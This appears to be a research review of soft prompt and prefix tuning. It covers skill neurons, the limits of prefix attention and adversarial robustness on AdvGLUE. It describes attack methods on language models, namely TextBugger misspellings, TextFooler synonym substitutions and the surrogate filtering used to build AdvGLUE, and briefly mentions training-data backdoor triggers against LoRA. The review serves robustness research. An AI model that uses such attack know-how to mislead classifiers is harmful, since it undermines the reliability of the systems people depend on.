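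Average similarities support the explanation better. On T5-XXL, the average overlap in activated neurons is 62.0% for two prompts trained on the same task from different random starts, 52.7% for prompts from different tasks of the same type, and 46.1% for prompts from different types. The position-by-position cosine similarity is nearly the same for the last two groups (2.8% and 2.4%). Prompts for tasks of the same type can therefore have very little vector similarity and still activate more of the same neurons than prompts for unrelated tasks do. However, most of the overlap is common to prompts for all tasks.

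### Skill neurons

Neuron overlap counts every neuron equally, though many probably have nothing to do with the task. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) looks for "skill neurons", individual neurons whose activation predicts the correct label. For a task with two labels, the method has five steps.

1. Train a prompt, run it on the training set, and average the neuron's activation at one prompt token. This average is the baseline activation.
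2. On the validation set, count the neuron as predicting "positive" whenever its activation at that token is above the baseline, and "negative" otherwise. Its accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.
3. Take the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy. This is the neuron's predictivity at that token.
4. Repeat for every token in the prompt and keep the highest value.
5. Do the same with prompts trained from five random seeds, and average the results.

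Suppose the validation set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and a neuron is above its baseline on 45 of the positive ones and 10 of the negative ones. Its predictions are correct for 45 positive and 40 negative reviews, so its accuracy is 0.85. A neuron that is above its baseline on 5 positive and 40 negative reviews has an accuracy of 0.15. It is just as informative, because reversing its predictions would make 85 of them correct, so the third step also gives it a predictivity of 0.85. If the best tokens in the five prompts give 0.85, 0.83, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.87, the neuron's final predictivity is 0.85.

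MNLI has three labels, so Wang and colleagues looked for one neuron that separates "follows" from "contradicts" and another that separates "neutral" from the other two. A simple classifier then predicted the label from the two neurons' activations.

The method measures activations at the prompt's own positions. These can reflect the input only if the prompt's positions can attend to the text after them, as they can in RoBERTa and in T5's encoder, the half of the model that reads the input. In a decoder-only model, positions at the front can't attend to later ones, so their activations are the same for every input. Most current chatbots are decoder-only, so the method would need changing to work on them.

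### Were the neurons useful before prompt tuning?

Wang and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on seven tasks and found highly predictive neurons in nearly all of them. To find out where these neurons came from, they repeated the search with random, untrained prompts, and then with random prompts in a copy of the model with random weights. The middle three columns of the table show the percentage accuracy of the best neuron, or of a small set of neurons for tasks with three labels. The last column shows the accuracy of the whole model with a trained prompt.

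| Task | Guessing | Neurons: random model | Neurons: random prompt | Neurons: trained prompt | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| TweetEval | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
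| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

With a trained prompt, a single neuron does about as well as the whole model on all five tasks with two labels. Luck in picking the best of tens of thousands of neurons can't explain a score of 92%, because the same search in a random model finds no neuron that scores close to that.

The results with random prompts suggest that much of this information comes from pretraining. On SST-2, the best neuron under a random prompt is right 78.1% of the time. Su and colleagues measured RoBERTa-base's own accuracy under a random prompt and got 50.8%, about as good as guessing. The model already held information about sentiment, but its answers didn't reflect it until the prompt was trained. Untuned written prompts gave similar results to random ones, with 83.3% on SST-2 and 75.1% on IMDB.

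Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates skill neurons and that prompt tuning only reveals them. That fits the two topic tasks, AG News and DBpedia, where training the prompt adds at most 3 points. It fits MNLI much less well, because the neurons there are only 6.5 points better than guessing under a random prompt but 41.4 points better under a trained one. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so pretraining must have supplied the computation the neurons perform, but they did little to separate the labels until the trained prompt changed their input vectors. TweetEval isn't evidence either way, since the random model does as well as the pretrained one with a random prompt.

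*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives further evidence that prompts depend on pretraining. It used prefix-tuning to extract linguistic information from GPT-2, an early decoder-only model. With a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights, the method did barely better than always giving the most common label. The prefix had apparently learned which label was most common in the training set, but little else.

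A skill neuron might also respond to particular words instead of encoding a more general ability. Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random ones and found that the ranking of neurons by predictivity hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. So the neurons don't depend on whether the model has to answer "positive" or some unrelated word. Their check on input words is less convincing. They listed the words most closely related to the best SST-2 neuron and concluded that these carry no sentiment, but the words at one end of the list include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural". A neuron that responds to words like these could help classify many film reviews correctly without encoding sentiment more generally.

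### What happens when the neurons stop working?

A neuron's activation may predict the answer even if the model doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by adding random noise to their activations, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. On TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled for sentiment, accuracy also fell quickly when they ranked neurons by how well they predicted sentiment in the film reviews of SST-2 or IMDB, so those neurons matter for tweets too. Across the seven tasks, disturbing the top neurons for another task of the same type reduced accuracy more than disturbing those for a task of a different type.

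The same neurons mattered when Wang and colleagues adapted the model with adapters or with BitFit, which trains only the biases. Both methods leave the neurons' main weights unchanged from pretraining. This makes it less likely that prompt tuning produced these neurons.

In the reverse test, they kept only the most predictive 2% of neurons working in the top 9 of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. Prompt tuning on this reduced model scored 89.3% on SST-2 (down from 91.8%), 69.0% on TweetEval (down from 70.0%) and 70.0% on MNLI (down from 76.8%). A small share of the neurons in those layers therefore accounts for most of the performance, although the other 98% still contribute something, at least on MNLI.

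Ackermann and Ohmer repeated much of this on eight datasets, using RoBERTa-base and the encoder of T5-base. Both models have a few highly predictive neurons for each dataset, mostly in the upper layers, and the neurons' rankings are similar for tasks of the same type. In T5, the best neurons are sometimes less accurate than the whole model, perhaps because better ones are in the decoder, the half that generates the output, where the method doesn't work.

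Ackermann and Ohmer set the activations of the most predictive neurons to zero, starting with 1% of them and going up to 15%. In both T5 and RoBERTa, accuracy fell much further than when they set the same number of random neurons to zero. They chose this method over adding noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same amount of noise would affect the two models differently.

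The comparison with random neurons is weaker for T5 than it looks. Most of T5's neurons are inactive on any given input, so many of the randomly chosen ones were already at zero and silencing them changed nothing. A fairer test would choose randomly among neurons that are normally active. Inactivity also raises the correlations between tasks, because neurons that never activate rank near the bottom for every task. RoBERTa has neither problem, so its results are stronger evidence.

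One other result links skill neurons to transfer more directly. When Wang and colleagues calculated neuron overlap using only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, its rank correlation with zero-shot transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71, which means it accounted for about half of the variation in rank, up from about 28%. But the test covered only seven tasks of three types, on a single small model. The experiments with noise and silencing measured each prompt's accuracy only on its own task. They show that tasks of the same type rely on some of the same neurons, but not that a borrowed prompt works because of those neurons. Showing that would require disabling the neurons and measuring how much transfer is lost.

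### What a prompt can do to attention

The experiments with neurons suggest that prompts use existing abilities, but they don't explain why training a prompt wouldn't create new ones. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a reason based on the mathematics of attention.

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights. For position $i$, a head computes a score $z_{ij}$ for every position $j$ in the text, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

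$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}.$$

Each position also has a value vector $v_j$, and the head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

Now put a single prompt token in front, at position 0. The scores between the input tokens stay the same, because neither their vectors nor the weights have changed. The only difference is an extra term in the denominator:

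$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{z_{i0}} + \sum_r e^{z_{ir}}} = (1-\alpha)\,A_{ij}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{z_{i0}}}{e^{z_{i0}} + \sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}.$$

The prompt token receives the share $\alpha$, and the share of every input token is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. For example, two input tokens with exponentiated scores of 7 and 3 have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 without the prompt. Adding a prompt token with an exponentiated score of 15 raises the total to 25, so $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the input tokens get 0.28 and 0.12. Their ratio is still 7 to 3, and no choice of prompt vector can change it in this head.

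The head's output becomes

$$t'_i = (1-\alpha)\,t_i + \alpha v_0.$$

The prompt can only weaken the head's original output and add a multiple of $v_0$, whose direction is the same for every input. The input affects only how much of $v_0$ the head adds. Fine-tuning can also change the weights that produce the attention scores, so it can turn attention shares of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.2 and 0.8.

A prompt of several tokens can add several directions, one for each token. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the prefix made little use of the extra directions. They suspect this is because each prefix vector must both attract attention and set the direction of the change, and these roles conflict.

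Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) contains a similar analysis of the output. They add an analysis of what prefix-tuning prevents a model from learning. They trained a small transformer with one attention head to sort numbers into ascending order, then tried to make it sort them into descending order. Fine-tuning worked because the head could learn to attend to the largest number first, but with prefix-tuning the head kept attending to the zeros and the model failed.

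In one study, prefixes could steer a model towards a task it had learned in pretraining, and could combine pretrained skills to solve some similar new tasks, but could not teach it a completely new one. The small number of trained values wasn't the only reason, because fine-tuning the same number of values could be enough to learn the new task.

These experiments used prefix-tuning, but the limits also apply to soft prompts, since a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt by supplying the vectors the soft prompt would produce at each layer. A soft prompt cannot reproduce every prefix, and Li and Liang found that training vectors only at the input did significantly worse than training them at every layer.

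### How deeper layers loosen the limit

The derivation assumes that the input tokens' vectors are the same with and without the prompt. For a soft prompt, this is exactly true only in the first attention layer. That layer adds some of the prompt's direction to each input position, and the amount varies between positions because $\alpha$ does. The feed-forward layer then transforms the altered vectors. By the second attention layer, both the vectors and the scores computed from them have changed, so a ratio of 7 to 3 can change too. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the result as a theorem, also limited to a comparison within one layer.

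Petrov and colleagues checked the result on a real language model, LLaMA, by applying the prefix to its first layer. The ratios stayed the same, as the algebra requires. This confirms the derivation but doesn't show how much of the limit remains in the deeper layers.

Even within one layer, a prompt can do more than the example with one head suggests. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* points out that the formula applies to each head separately. Suppose one head gives two tokens shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the prompt takes 80% of the attention in the first head and none in the second, the first head's shares fall to 0.18 and 0.02, while the second head's don't change. The ratios within each head stay the same, but the layer as a whole now draws mostly on the second token. By turning some heads down, a prompt can therefore change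 which existing attention patterns dominate without creating a new one. This is close to what "calling up an ability" means in the leading explanation.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed attention ratios don't explain prefix-tuning's poor results on modern language models. It found that prefixes significantly change the attention patterns of deep models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Prefix-tuning still did worse than LoRA on three benchmarks with a similar number of trained values, so the paper attributes the poor results to the size of $\alpha$. When the prefix is long compared with the input, $\alpha$ is large and the prefix outweighs the input, while a long input makes $\alpha$ small, so the prefix has little effect.

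If all tokens had equal attention scores, a 100-token prompt would receive 83% of the attention before a 20-token sentence but only 17% before a 500-token review. Training can compensate by raising or lowering the prompt's scores, but a prompt trained on short texts may be poorly adjusted for long ones.

To avoid this trade-off, a new method moved the prefix out of the attention calculation. It beat prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points in six tests with few training examples. But it also replaced the prefix with a trainable matrix, which can represent more than a prefix can. The improvement could come from either change, so it doesn't show that the trade-off was the main problem.

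Yu and colleagues prove a related result for written prompts. When the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to all queries of the same length that end in the same token.

### Proofs that prompts can do more

Several proofs seem to contradict this. Petrov and colleagues themselves prove that there is a transformer that can produce any of the $V^N$ possible outputs of length $N$ from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, depending on the values in one soft prompt vector. A single written token can select at most $V$ different outputs. For a vocabulary of 10 tokens and outputs of length 3, that means 1,000 outputs with the soft prompt and at most 10 with the written token. A second proof shows that there is a transformer in which one soft prompt vector can set the reply to each possible one-token input independently.

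These transformers look up answers from a list encoded in the prompt vector, using weights that the proof chooses for this purpose. The attention pattern doesn't have to change, so the proofs are compatible with the limit on attention. They show that transformers *can* use the extra room in a continuous vector, and a pretrained model does this to some extent. In LLaMA-7B, trying each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary as a written prompt gave 24,426 different continuations. Petrov and colleagues varied one soft prompt vector and found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens, without searching exhaustively.

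Other work, including *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* and *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), examines whether prompts can make a fixed transformer approximate any function. Yu and colleagues review this work and report that the positive results again use transformers designed for the proof. Prompts can make these transformers approximate certain classes of functions, and can make another specially designed transformer carry out any computation that a computer can. Some of this research also proves limits for transformers with a single attention layer.

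The proofs rule out the claim that soft prompts are weak in every transformer. They are much weaker evidence about T5 or RoBERTa, whose weights come from pretraining on text, not from a construction that makes them easy to control. The failures in practice are more informative about those models. Prompts did well on the tasks they were trained on, so the models evidently had the abilities those tasks required. The prompts failed on other types of task, which suggests that a trained prompt selects one set of abilities and doesn't make the rest available.

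*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on many tasks as behaving like a Bayesian predictor. The model starts with expectations based on the whole mixture of tasks and narrows them as it reads, and a prompt works as extra evidence about which task the model faces. From this theory, the paper derives criteria for when a prompt can make the model perform optimally on a task and when its weights must be changed instead.

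On this view, prompts for two sentiment datasets transfer because they are evidence for much the same task. The criteria are hard to apply to models like T5 and RoBERTa because ordinary pretraining text isn't divided into tasks. Without that division, the theory can't yet explain why a prompt trained on one inference dataset, MNLI, raised accuracy on the small CB dataset, while a prompt trained on another, DocNLI, lowered it.

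## How far does accuracy fall on adversarial inputs?

Ackermann and Ohmer also tested the prompts from their transfer experiments on altered inputs for the same tasks. They again used RoBERTa-base (125 million weights) and T5-base, with 100 vectors in each prompt. For each model and dataset, they took one prompt from Su and colleagues and trained four more from other random seeds.

Ackermann and Ohmer took their altered inputs from *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), using its versions of QQP (paraphrase detection), SST-2 (sentiment analysis) and QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). They dropped a fourth task, RTE, because accuracy with their prompts was only 55% to 60% even on the ordinary version.

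The table gives the average accuracy of the five prompts and the standard deviation between them.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 8.0 |
| QNLI | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 3.5 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 3.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 4.5 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 3.3 |

Accuracy fell by 45.3 to 53.4 points on RoBERTa and by 29.5 to 48.6 points on T5. All three tasks have two labels, so random guessing would get about 50% right. RoBERTa scored below that on every task, and T5 did on SST-2.

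### How AdvGLUE selects its examples

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE mostly from GLUE's development sets, using 14 attack methods. TextBugger misspells the words that most affect a model's answer, while TextFooler replaces such words with synonyms. Other methods rephrase the whole sentence or add distracting text. In one example, changing "bubble" to "bybble" changed the prediction for a favourable sentence about a film from positive to negative.

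The automatic word changes and rephrasings then went through several filters.

1. The attack produces an altered example that fools one of three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa or a combination of several RoBERTa models, all fine-tuned on GLUE.
2. The example stays only if it also fools the other two surrogates.
3. It must remain close to the original. For word changes, this means altering no more than 15% of the words.
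4. Five people label it. At least four must agree, and their label must match the original one.

In Wang and colleagues' word-level attacks on SST-2, 62% of the altered examples were dropped because they didn't fool all three surrogate models, 16% because they changed too much, and only 12% because of the human labels. The filtering therefore selects mainly for mistakes that several models share. In their summary, however, Wang and colleagues attribute the 90% of altered examples that failed to changed meanings and misled annotators.

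People still label the remaining examples well. A single annotator agreed with the majority label 87% of the time on SST-2, 85% on QNLI and 89% on QQP. On ordinary GLUE examples, the same pool of annotators was right 89%, 86% and 86% of the time. The adversarial figures are inflated because examples that divided the annotators had already been removed, but the comparison still suggests that unreadable text is not the main reason for the prompts' low scores.

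Besides small alterations, AdvGLUE includes sentences from earlier collections of difficult cases, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." These make up 11% to 15% of the hidden test sets for the three tasks. A model that fails on them may have trouble with negation or the order of events, which is a different weakness from being misled by a typo. Ackermann and Ohmer report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show which kinds of example the prompts failed on.

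### Why a model can do worse than guessing

A model that could extract no information from the altered text would score about 50% on a balanced two-label task. To score well below that, it must be systematically wrong, which the second filter makes likely. An example passed this filter only if all three surrogates misclassified it, so the surrogates would score 0% on the examples that passed. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the surrogates will also get many of these examples wrong.

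Suppose a model repeats the surrogates' mistake on a share $s$ of the examples and has its usual accuracy $a$ on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$(1 - s)\,a.$$

For RoBERTa on QNLI, $a$ is 90.4% and the adversarial accuracy is 45.1%, so $s$ is about 50%. For T5, $s$ is 35%. The calculation is rough because the human-written and distracting examples didn't go through the filter, but it shows how a model can score below chance while still handling about half of the examples normally.

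It also makes the comparison between the two models hard to interpret. Ackermann and Ohmer say T5 probably scored higher because RoBERTa-base is closely related to the surrogates and T5 isn't. If attackers had used T5 as a surrogate, the order might have been reversed.

Wang and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a model could do well on AdvGLUE by making different mistakes from the surrogates. They reply that the examples also cause errors in other kinds of model. ELECTRA, which was pretrained differently, averaged 41.7 on AdvGLUE after fine-tuning, below RoBERTa-large's 50.2, even though ELECTRA did better on ordinary GLUE. The examples therefore exploit weaknesses that extend beyond the surrogates' family, but one unrelated model's low score doesn't show that the test is equally hard for all models.

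### How much can such small test sets show?

AdvGLUE's main test sets are hidden, and researchers have to submit a model to get a score. Ackermann and Ohmer also wanted to record individual neurons' activity, so they used the public development sets, which are much smaller. The QQP set has 78 examples, so one answer changes the score by 1.3 points. The QNLI and SST-2 sets have 148 examples each.

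The uncertainty from testing on a limited number of examples can be estimated with the standard error. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The next table applies this formula to the adversarial scores. It also gives the score a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

| Test set | Examples | Always the more common label | RoBERTa (standard error) | T5 (standard error) |
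|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQQP | 78 | 59.0 | 37.2 (5.5) | 59.2 (5.6) |
| AdvQNLI | 148 | 50.0 | 45.1 (4.1) | 60.1 (4.0) |
| AdvSST-2 | 148 | 51.4 | 45.3 (4.1) | 45.4 (4.1) |

The falls in accuracy are far too large to be due to small samples. Even the smallest, T5's 29.5 points on QQP, is more than five standard errors.

The evidence that scores are above or below chance is weaker. Ackermann and Ohmer conclude that RoBERTa is below chance on all three sets, but its QNLI and SST-2 scores are within 1.5 standard errors of both 50% and the accuracy of always giving the more common label. Only its QQP score is clearly low, at about 2.3 standard errors below 50%. They also count T5 as above chance on QQP and QNLI. Its QNLI score supports this, at about 2.5 standard errors above 50%, but its 59.2% on QQP is no better than always answering that the two questions differ.

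T5's prompts had an average F1 score of 48.2 on AdvQQP, so they weren't giving the same answer every time. If this is the F1 for the "equivalent" label, as is usual for QQP, the average F1 and accuracy together imply that a typical prompt labelled about 15 of the 32 true paraphrases and about 15 of the 46 other pairs as equivalent. Those rates are 46% and 32%, a difference of 14 points with a standard error of about 11. T5 may have kept some ability to recognise paraphrases in altered text, but 78 examples are too few to establish it. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives about 16 of the true paraphrases and 33 of the other pairs, so it labelled a larger share of the other pairs as equivalent.

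These standard errors may understate the real uncertainty, because the formula assumes the examples are independent and AdvGLUE can contain several altered versions of one original. For example, Wang and colleagues' illustrations include a question about the population of the Dutch Republic twice, once with a misspelling in the accompanying sentence and once with a web address added to the question. A model that has trouble with that question will probably fail both times.

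RoBERTa's five prompts had a standard deviation of 4.1 points on adversarial QQP, which has 78 examples, compared with 0.2 on the ordinary development set, which has about 40,000. This does not establish that prompts of equal quality differ widely in robustness, because two equally robust prompts that disagree only on borderline cases could differ by this much on 78 examples. Of the six adversarial results, only T5's standard deviation of 8.0 on QQP is clearly larger than its standard error.

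The comparison between the models is more reliable. T5 leads RoBERTa by 22.0 points on QQP and 15.0 on QNLI, and both gaps are more than 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. On SST-2 the two models are 0.1 points apart.

### The odd score on ordinary SST-2

RoBERTa's accuracy of 98.7% on ordinary SST-2 is suspiciously high. The skill neuron experiments got 91.8% with the same model, task and method. Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which is more than twice the size, and reached only 96.0%.

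The standard deviation of 2.6 makes the figure odder still. Since no prompt can score above 100%, four of the five prompts must have scored at least 99% and the other about 94% to give that standard deviation with an average of 98.7%. For example, four scores of 100% and one of 93.5% would give both figures.

A score of about 94% is believable for this model, but four near-perfect scores are not. They may come from an error in the evaluation, such as testing on sentences that were also used in training. Ackermann and Ohmer trained four of the prompts and took the fifth from Su and colleagues, which matches the four-to-one split in scores, though this may be a coincidence. The figure is the same in their 2023 preprint and in the version published at LREC-COLING 2024. If the true accuracy is nearer 94%, the fall on SST-2 is about 48 points instead of 53, and the main finding still holds.

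The published drops in accuracy come from comparing a full development set with a small, selected set of altered examples, so part of the difference could be due to the choice of sentences. Testing each prompt on the original versions of the altered sentences would give a cleaner comparison.

### Attacks aimed at the prompt itself

Wang and colleagues finished the AdvGLUE examples in 2021 without access to the tuned prompts, and Ackermann and Ohmer tested every prompt on the same fixed list of examples. An adaptive attack could therefore lower accuracy below the figures in the first table.

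Accuracies on AdvGLUE could be far above the lowest that an attack could cause. When TextFooler attacked the surrogate models directly on SST-2, it succeeded 95.4% of the time. Only 9.0% of its attacks still counted as successes after filtering, but much of that drop came from the requirement to fool all three surrogates, which wouldn't matter to someone attacking a single system. Human annotators accepted nearly half of all the word-level SST-2 examples they reviewed. These results suggest that a direct attack could find many more valid examples than AdvGLUE kept, but they don't show how far a tuned prompt's accuracy would fall.

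Direct attacks on models adapted with LoRA, rather than with soft prompts, give some idea of how far accuracy could fall. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), accuracy fell from 90.5% to 15.4% on a T5 model with 770 million weights, but only from 92.3% to 75.2% on OPT, a decoder-only model with 1.3 billion weights. Such results may overstate the loss unless people check that the altered texts keep their original meaning.

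In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) tested prefix-tuning, the closest relative of prompt tuning, on three text classification benchmarks under five types of attack. They concluded that the standard method lacks robustness, so the weakness also affects methods that place vectors beyond the input.

AdvGLUE's examples are the small minority of alterations that fooled every surrogate model, so they will usually do more harm than an ordinary user's typos. A prompt's accuracy on AdvGLUE should be between its accuracy on casually misspelt text and its accuracy against an attacker who can query it repeatedly.

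### Is prompt tuning more robust than fine-tuning?

Lester and colleagues had expected frozen weights to help when the kind of text changes, and the same reasoning might apply to adversarial inputs. Ackermann and Ohmer compared their own scores with those Wang and colleagues had published for fine-tuned models and found no such advantage. They inferred that the weakness probably arises in pretraining and persists however the model is adapted.

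The comparison isn't controlled. The fine-tuned models were the large versions of RoBERTa and T5, and Wang and colleagues tested them on the hidden test sets, which have a different balance of labels. The table shows the accuracies side by side and, in brackets, the score for always giving the more common label.

| Task | RoBERTa-base, prompt | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | T5-base, prompt | T5-large, fine-tuned |
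|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 37.2 (59.0) | 57.1 (70.4) | 59.2 (59.0) | 63.0 (70.4) |
| QNLI | 45.1 (50.0) | 52.5 (59.3) | 60.1 (50.0) | 57.6 (59.3) |
| SST-2 | 45.3 (51.4) | 58.5 (58.5) | 45.4 (51.4) | 60.6 (58.5) |

Fine-tuning has the higher accuracy in five of the six pairs, by as much as 19.9 points. Much of this lead could come from model size rather than from prompt tuning being less robust. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) ran TextFooler against fine-tuned GPT, BERT and RoBERTa models and found that it reduced accuracy more in the smaller ones.

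On the hidden QQP set, always answering "not equivalent" would score 70.4%, well above both fine-tuned models. Only T5-large on SST-2 does better than always choosing the more common label, by 2.1 points. Against this baseline, the fine-tuned models also did very badly, and their apparent lead over prompt tuning shrinks or disappears.

Other results in AdvGLUE give some support to the idea that pretraining matters more than the adaptation method. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average score ranged from 33.7 for BERT-large to 60.9 for the newer DeBERTa-large. RoBERTa's average ranged only from 46.0 to 53.7 across three training methods meant to improve robustness, compared with 50.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. All of these methods update the model's weights, so the results don't show what happens when the weights stay frozen.

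The evidence shows that freezing the weights is not enough to protect a model. It doesn't show whether a soft prompt is slightly more or less robust than fine-tuning. To find out, researchers would need to compare both methods on the same pretrained model, with the same examples and with attacks made separately against each finished system.

### LoRA and newer models

Recent work has compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more often than it has tested soft prompts. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* concludes from 2024 experiments on T5 and OPT that LoRA made no difference to how often attacks succeeded. By contrast, a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to both noise and adversarial changes, according to *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026).

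*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning against several backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen trigger later causes errors. In one test, LoRA's F1 was 90.1 and full fine-tuning's was 85.7. This is weak evidence about robustness to adversarial inputs, where the attacker can change only the input to a finished model.

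Cohen and colleagues tested adapted models on random damage to the text rather than changes chosen by an attacker. They trained DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a task that involves naming the relation between two words. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 60.7% when they deleted a character, and to 56.8% when they swapped two characters. These are large losses for random typos, but the input is only two words, so the model has no surrounding text to help it recover a damaged one.

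They saw smaller but still substantial losses on longer texts with decoder-only models. A LoRA-adapted LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights answered questions about tweets with an F1 of 68.1 on clean text, 56.1 with deleted words and 51.6 with deleted characters. LLaMA-3.2, with 1 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer to 58.9% of SQuAD questions on clean text and 32.4% after word swaps. The training sets had only 200 examples each, so models adapted with more data might lose less accuracy. Deleting or swapping words can also remove information needed for the answer, a problem that AdvGLUE's human checks were meant to prevent.

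*Small Data, Big Noise* covers LoRA, adapters, BitFit and full fine-tuning, but not soft prompts. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) also studies LoRA. It examines which parts of a generated text become unstable when someone changes the request slightly without changing its meaning, something a single accuracy score for a label can't measure.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) found that, in image models, the balance between accuracy and adversarial robustness depends on which parts of the model are trained, and that the best choice varies with the difficulty of the task. Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image, by contrast, closely followed ordinary accuracy. Soft prompts show a similar separation between the two kinds of robustness, but the results for particular methods may not carry over to text, because changing pixels is different from changing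 words.

None of the studies described here attacks a soft prompt, a LoRA adaptation and a fully fine-tuned copy of the same current model under the same conditions. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) describes the robustness of parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA and prefix-tuning, as unexplored. This is largely true of direct comparisons, but it overlooks the experiments of Yang and Liu and of Ackermann and Ohmer. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists AdvGLUE++, which extends AdvGLUE with examples aimed at newer language models, but the measured accuracies for tuned prompts on AdvGLUE still come from two models with fewer than 250 million weights.

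## Why does a prompt that survives a change of domain fail on adversarial inputs?

A soft prompt can transfer well and still have poor accuracy on adversarial inputs, because a transfer score is an average over texts that nobody chose for their difficulty, while an attacker looks for the inputs on which the prompt performs worst.

Suppose an attacker can make 100 different small changes to a review, and each has a 2% chance of misleading a model that gets the original right. If a user makes one of these changes by accident, the model will still be right 98% of the time. The attacker can try all 100, and if the chances are independent, at least one change will work with probability

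$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

The same model is then 98% accurate on random changes and 13% under attack. Real changes aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how much the two accuracies can differ.

Ordinary training does little to close this gap because it lowers the average error over the training examples, and an error on one change in 50 barely raises that average.

The gap also appears in models trained without soft prompts. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested every model on all five. With standard fine-tuning, their results average 91.3% on the dataset used for training and 86.7% on the other four, a loss of 4.6 points. In their tests, the synonym attack TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on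 SST-2 from 93.6% to 40.2%.

There are three possible reasons why damaging changes to the input are so easy to find, and more than one could be true. Attacks may stop the model from using its skill neurons. The frozen model may handle altered words badly whatever prompt comes before them. Or a prompt that is the same for every input may be unable to make the model give less weight to one altered word.

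### Do attacks disrupt the skill neurons?

Skill neurons are the neurons whose activation at a prompt token best predicts the correct label. Ackermann and Ohmer calculated every neuron's predictivity on both the ordinary and AdvGLUE versions of each task. They then measured the rank correlation between the two sets of values in each layer and averaged the correlations over layers.

In T5, the neurons that predict the label on ordinary text also tend to predict it on altered text, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.84 for the three tasks. This is not the case in RoBERTa, where the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.07 and only the one for QNLI differed significantly from zero. T5 was also more accurate on adversarial QQP and QNLI, so Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that robustness may depend on whether a model keeps activating the relevant skill neurons.

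They tested this by silencing neurons, or setting them to zero. On the adversarial versions of QQP and QNLI, they silenced the skill neurons identified on the ordinary versions, and on the ordinary versions they silenced those identified on the adversarial ones. In T5, both tests lowered accuracy more than silencing the same number of random neurons. In RoBERTa, neither test lowered accuracy more than silencing random neurons did, and sometimes the drop was smaller.

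The result for RoBERTa on adversarial data is hard to interpret because its accuracy there was already below 50%. Silencing useful neurons could not lower accuracy much further, and silencing neurons that pushed towards the wrong answer could even raise it. T5 has a similar problem on adversarial QQP, where it did no better than always giving the more common label. QNLI is therefore the clearest case, though T5's inactive neurons weaken the comparison with random neurons there too.

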